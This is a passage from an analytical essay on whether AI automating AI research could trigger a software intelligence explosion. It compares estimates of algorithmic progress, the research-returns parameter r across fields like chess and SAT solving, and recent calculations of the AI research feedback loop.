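| Grace's headline range, if hardware doubles in speed every two years | 2 to 4 years | 2.4- to 5.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 2.5 years | 4-fold |
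| Gundlach and colleagues, small language models | 28 months | 4.5-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large language models | 10 months | 58-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 8.4 months | 141-fold |

Only the rate for small models is close to Cotra's, and it does little to support her forecast, which concerned training runs far larger than any in 2020. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since even the original 16 months would have given too small a gain. Using Grace's headline range, which includes Cotra's figure, would not have made the forecast more accurate.

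Another comparison covers nearly the same years as Cotra's forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR and eight co-authors, reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. Cotra's rate would have given a sevenfold drop. Because the 700-fold figure compares training times, some of the drop came from hardware if the later runs used faster chips.

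An error this large greatly affects the forecast date. Algorithmic progress would cut the computation needed tenfold in 8.3 years at Cotra's rate, but in 2.3 years with a halving time of 8.4 months. Her forecast date can't be judged yet, and the starting estimate of the computation needed was uncertain by many factors of ten. In 2022 she moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since the rest would probably follow soon after.

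Another objection is that Grace's fields may be a poor guide to AI. A better SAT solver or factoring program gives the same answer sooner, and its makers know exactly what counts as an answer. AI researchers are trying to make programs learn things nobody can specify in advance. Companies also put far more money and people into deep learning than went into these fields. A few small teams write the leading SAT solvers, and the factoring records of the 2010s used a method from around 1990.

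Cotra had relied on much the same difference, but she took it as a reason to expect slower progress. A weak resemblance is a reason for wide uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is too high or too low.

### What more research buys

To model AI that does its own research, economists mostly use a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy. Applied to software, it is

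growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*.

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. If *β* is positive, improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort speeds up research at any given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way.

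If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant. That requires *β* times the growth rate of *A* to equal *λ* times the growth rate of *I*. The ratio

*r* = *λ* / *β*

is therefore the growth in software efficiency per unit of growth in research effort. If *r* is 2 and effort grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by about 20 percent a year.

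Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows down. The threshold is *r* = 1, just as it was *k* = 1 in the reactor.

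*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software. The third column of the table divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort. This shortcut is reliable only when both have grown steadily for a long time. The fourth column gives the paper's statistical estimates. The range for chess comes from the estimate's standard error of 0.15.

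| Field | Period | Simple ratio | Estimated *r* | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solving | 1997–2018 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The two estimates differ greatly in quality, but taken at face value, they imply that AI that researched chess engines would slow down and AI that researched SAT solvers would take off.

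### Chess and SAT as evidence

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network developers use to try out changes to the program. Effort rose and fell enough for its influence to be detectable, with a p-value of 0.004. The same test on American productivity since 1948 gave 0.13, which is not significant, partly because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel. The 67 years of productivity data are about as informative as three independent observations for telling *β* and *λ* apart.

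Even the chess estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. Developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, in which case progress partly drives effort. Erdil and colleagues also converted Elo points into efficiency at a fixed rate of about 99 points per doubling of speed. In Hippke's experiments with an earlier version of Stockfish, a doubling was worth anywhere from about 24 points to over 200, depending on how fast the engine was already running. In the formula, halving the points per doubling doubles *r*, so at 50 points Stockfish's *r* would be about 1.65, which is above the threshold instead of below it.

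The SAT estimate rests on a single observation, that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018. Erdil and colleagues inferred that rate, which nobody had measured, from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and the abstract of the experiment with the 1999 computer, which says that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. But that experiment counted solved problems instead of measuring speed. If hardware doubled solvers' speed only every 4.6 years, as Koch and colleagues found for planning problems, and algorithms did so at the same rate, the simple ratio falls from 4.2 to 1.8. If solving times fell by 10 percent a year, as Grace estimated, they halved every 6.6 years, and the ratio is about 1.3.

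The measure of effort is also doubtful. For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published on the subject. Most people who publish on SAT don't write the leading solvers, and the count leaves out the computers researchers use to test their ideas. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged these problems and offered the results partly as a demonstration of the method.

Later models rely heavily on estimates from this small group of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) modelled how much progress would speed up once AI could do AI research. It builds on an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which found an acceleration plausible. Both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

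One reader commented on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objecting that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI lab employees. The reader worried that others would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, learning by trial and error, and language models. Their ranges also fall on both sides of 1, and they consider the measures of effort and progress very imperfect. For language models, counting researchers misses a large part of the effort. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no more computers, waiting for experiments could still slow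 their work.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, with no further growth in staff or computing power. In their model, that requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort, which is *r*;
- the growth in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable;
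- the number of points that AI gains for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency.

They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, since a model gains about that many points when its training computation grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

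To see how far off that is, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

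The calculation now takes its inputs from language models and AI companies instead of the old fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues only to support a narrower point, that past software progress would not have accelerated without additional feedback. But the result of the calculation still depends on the value used for *r*.

| Value of *r* | Where it comes from | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
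|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Stockfish | 19% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 2.1 | Algorithms improving tenfold a year, research inputs threefold | 7% |
| 3.5 | SAT solvers | 4% |

With the SAT figure, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be more than enough. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year would also be more than enough if research inputs had only tripled, but they have probably grown faster than that recently, which would lower *r* again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that feedback is too weak is reasonable on current evidence, but doubling *r* would overturn it.

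Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and an April 2026 model did so 64 percent of the time. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8 percent chance.

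Even if the product exceeds 1, it may not stay above 1. AI might be good at making existing code run faster, where changes are quick to test, but much worse at finding new network designs. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part's computation, training would still need half as much computation as before.
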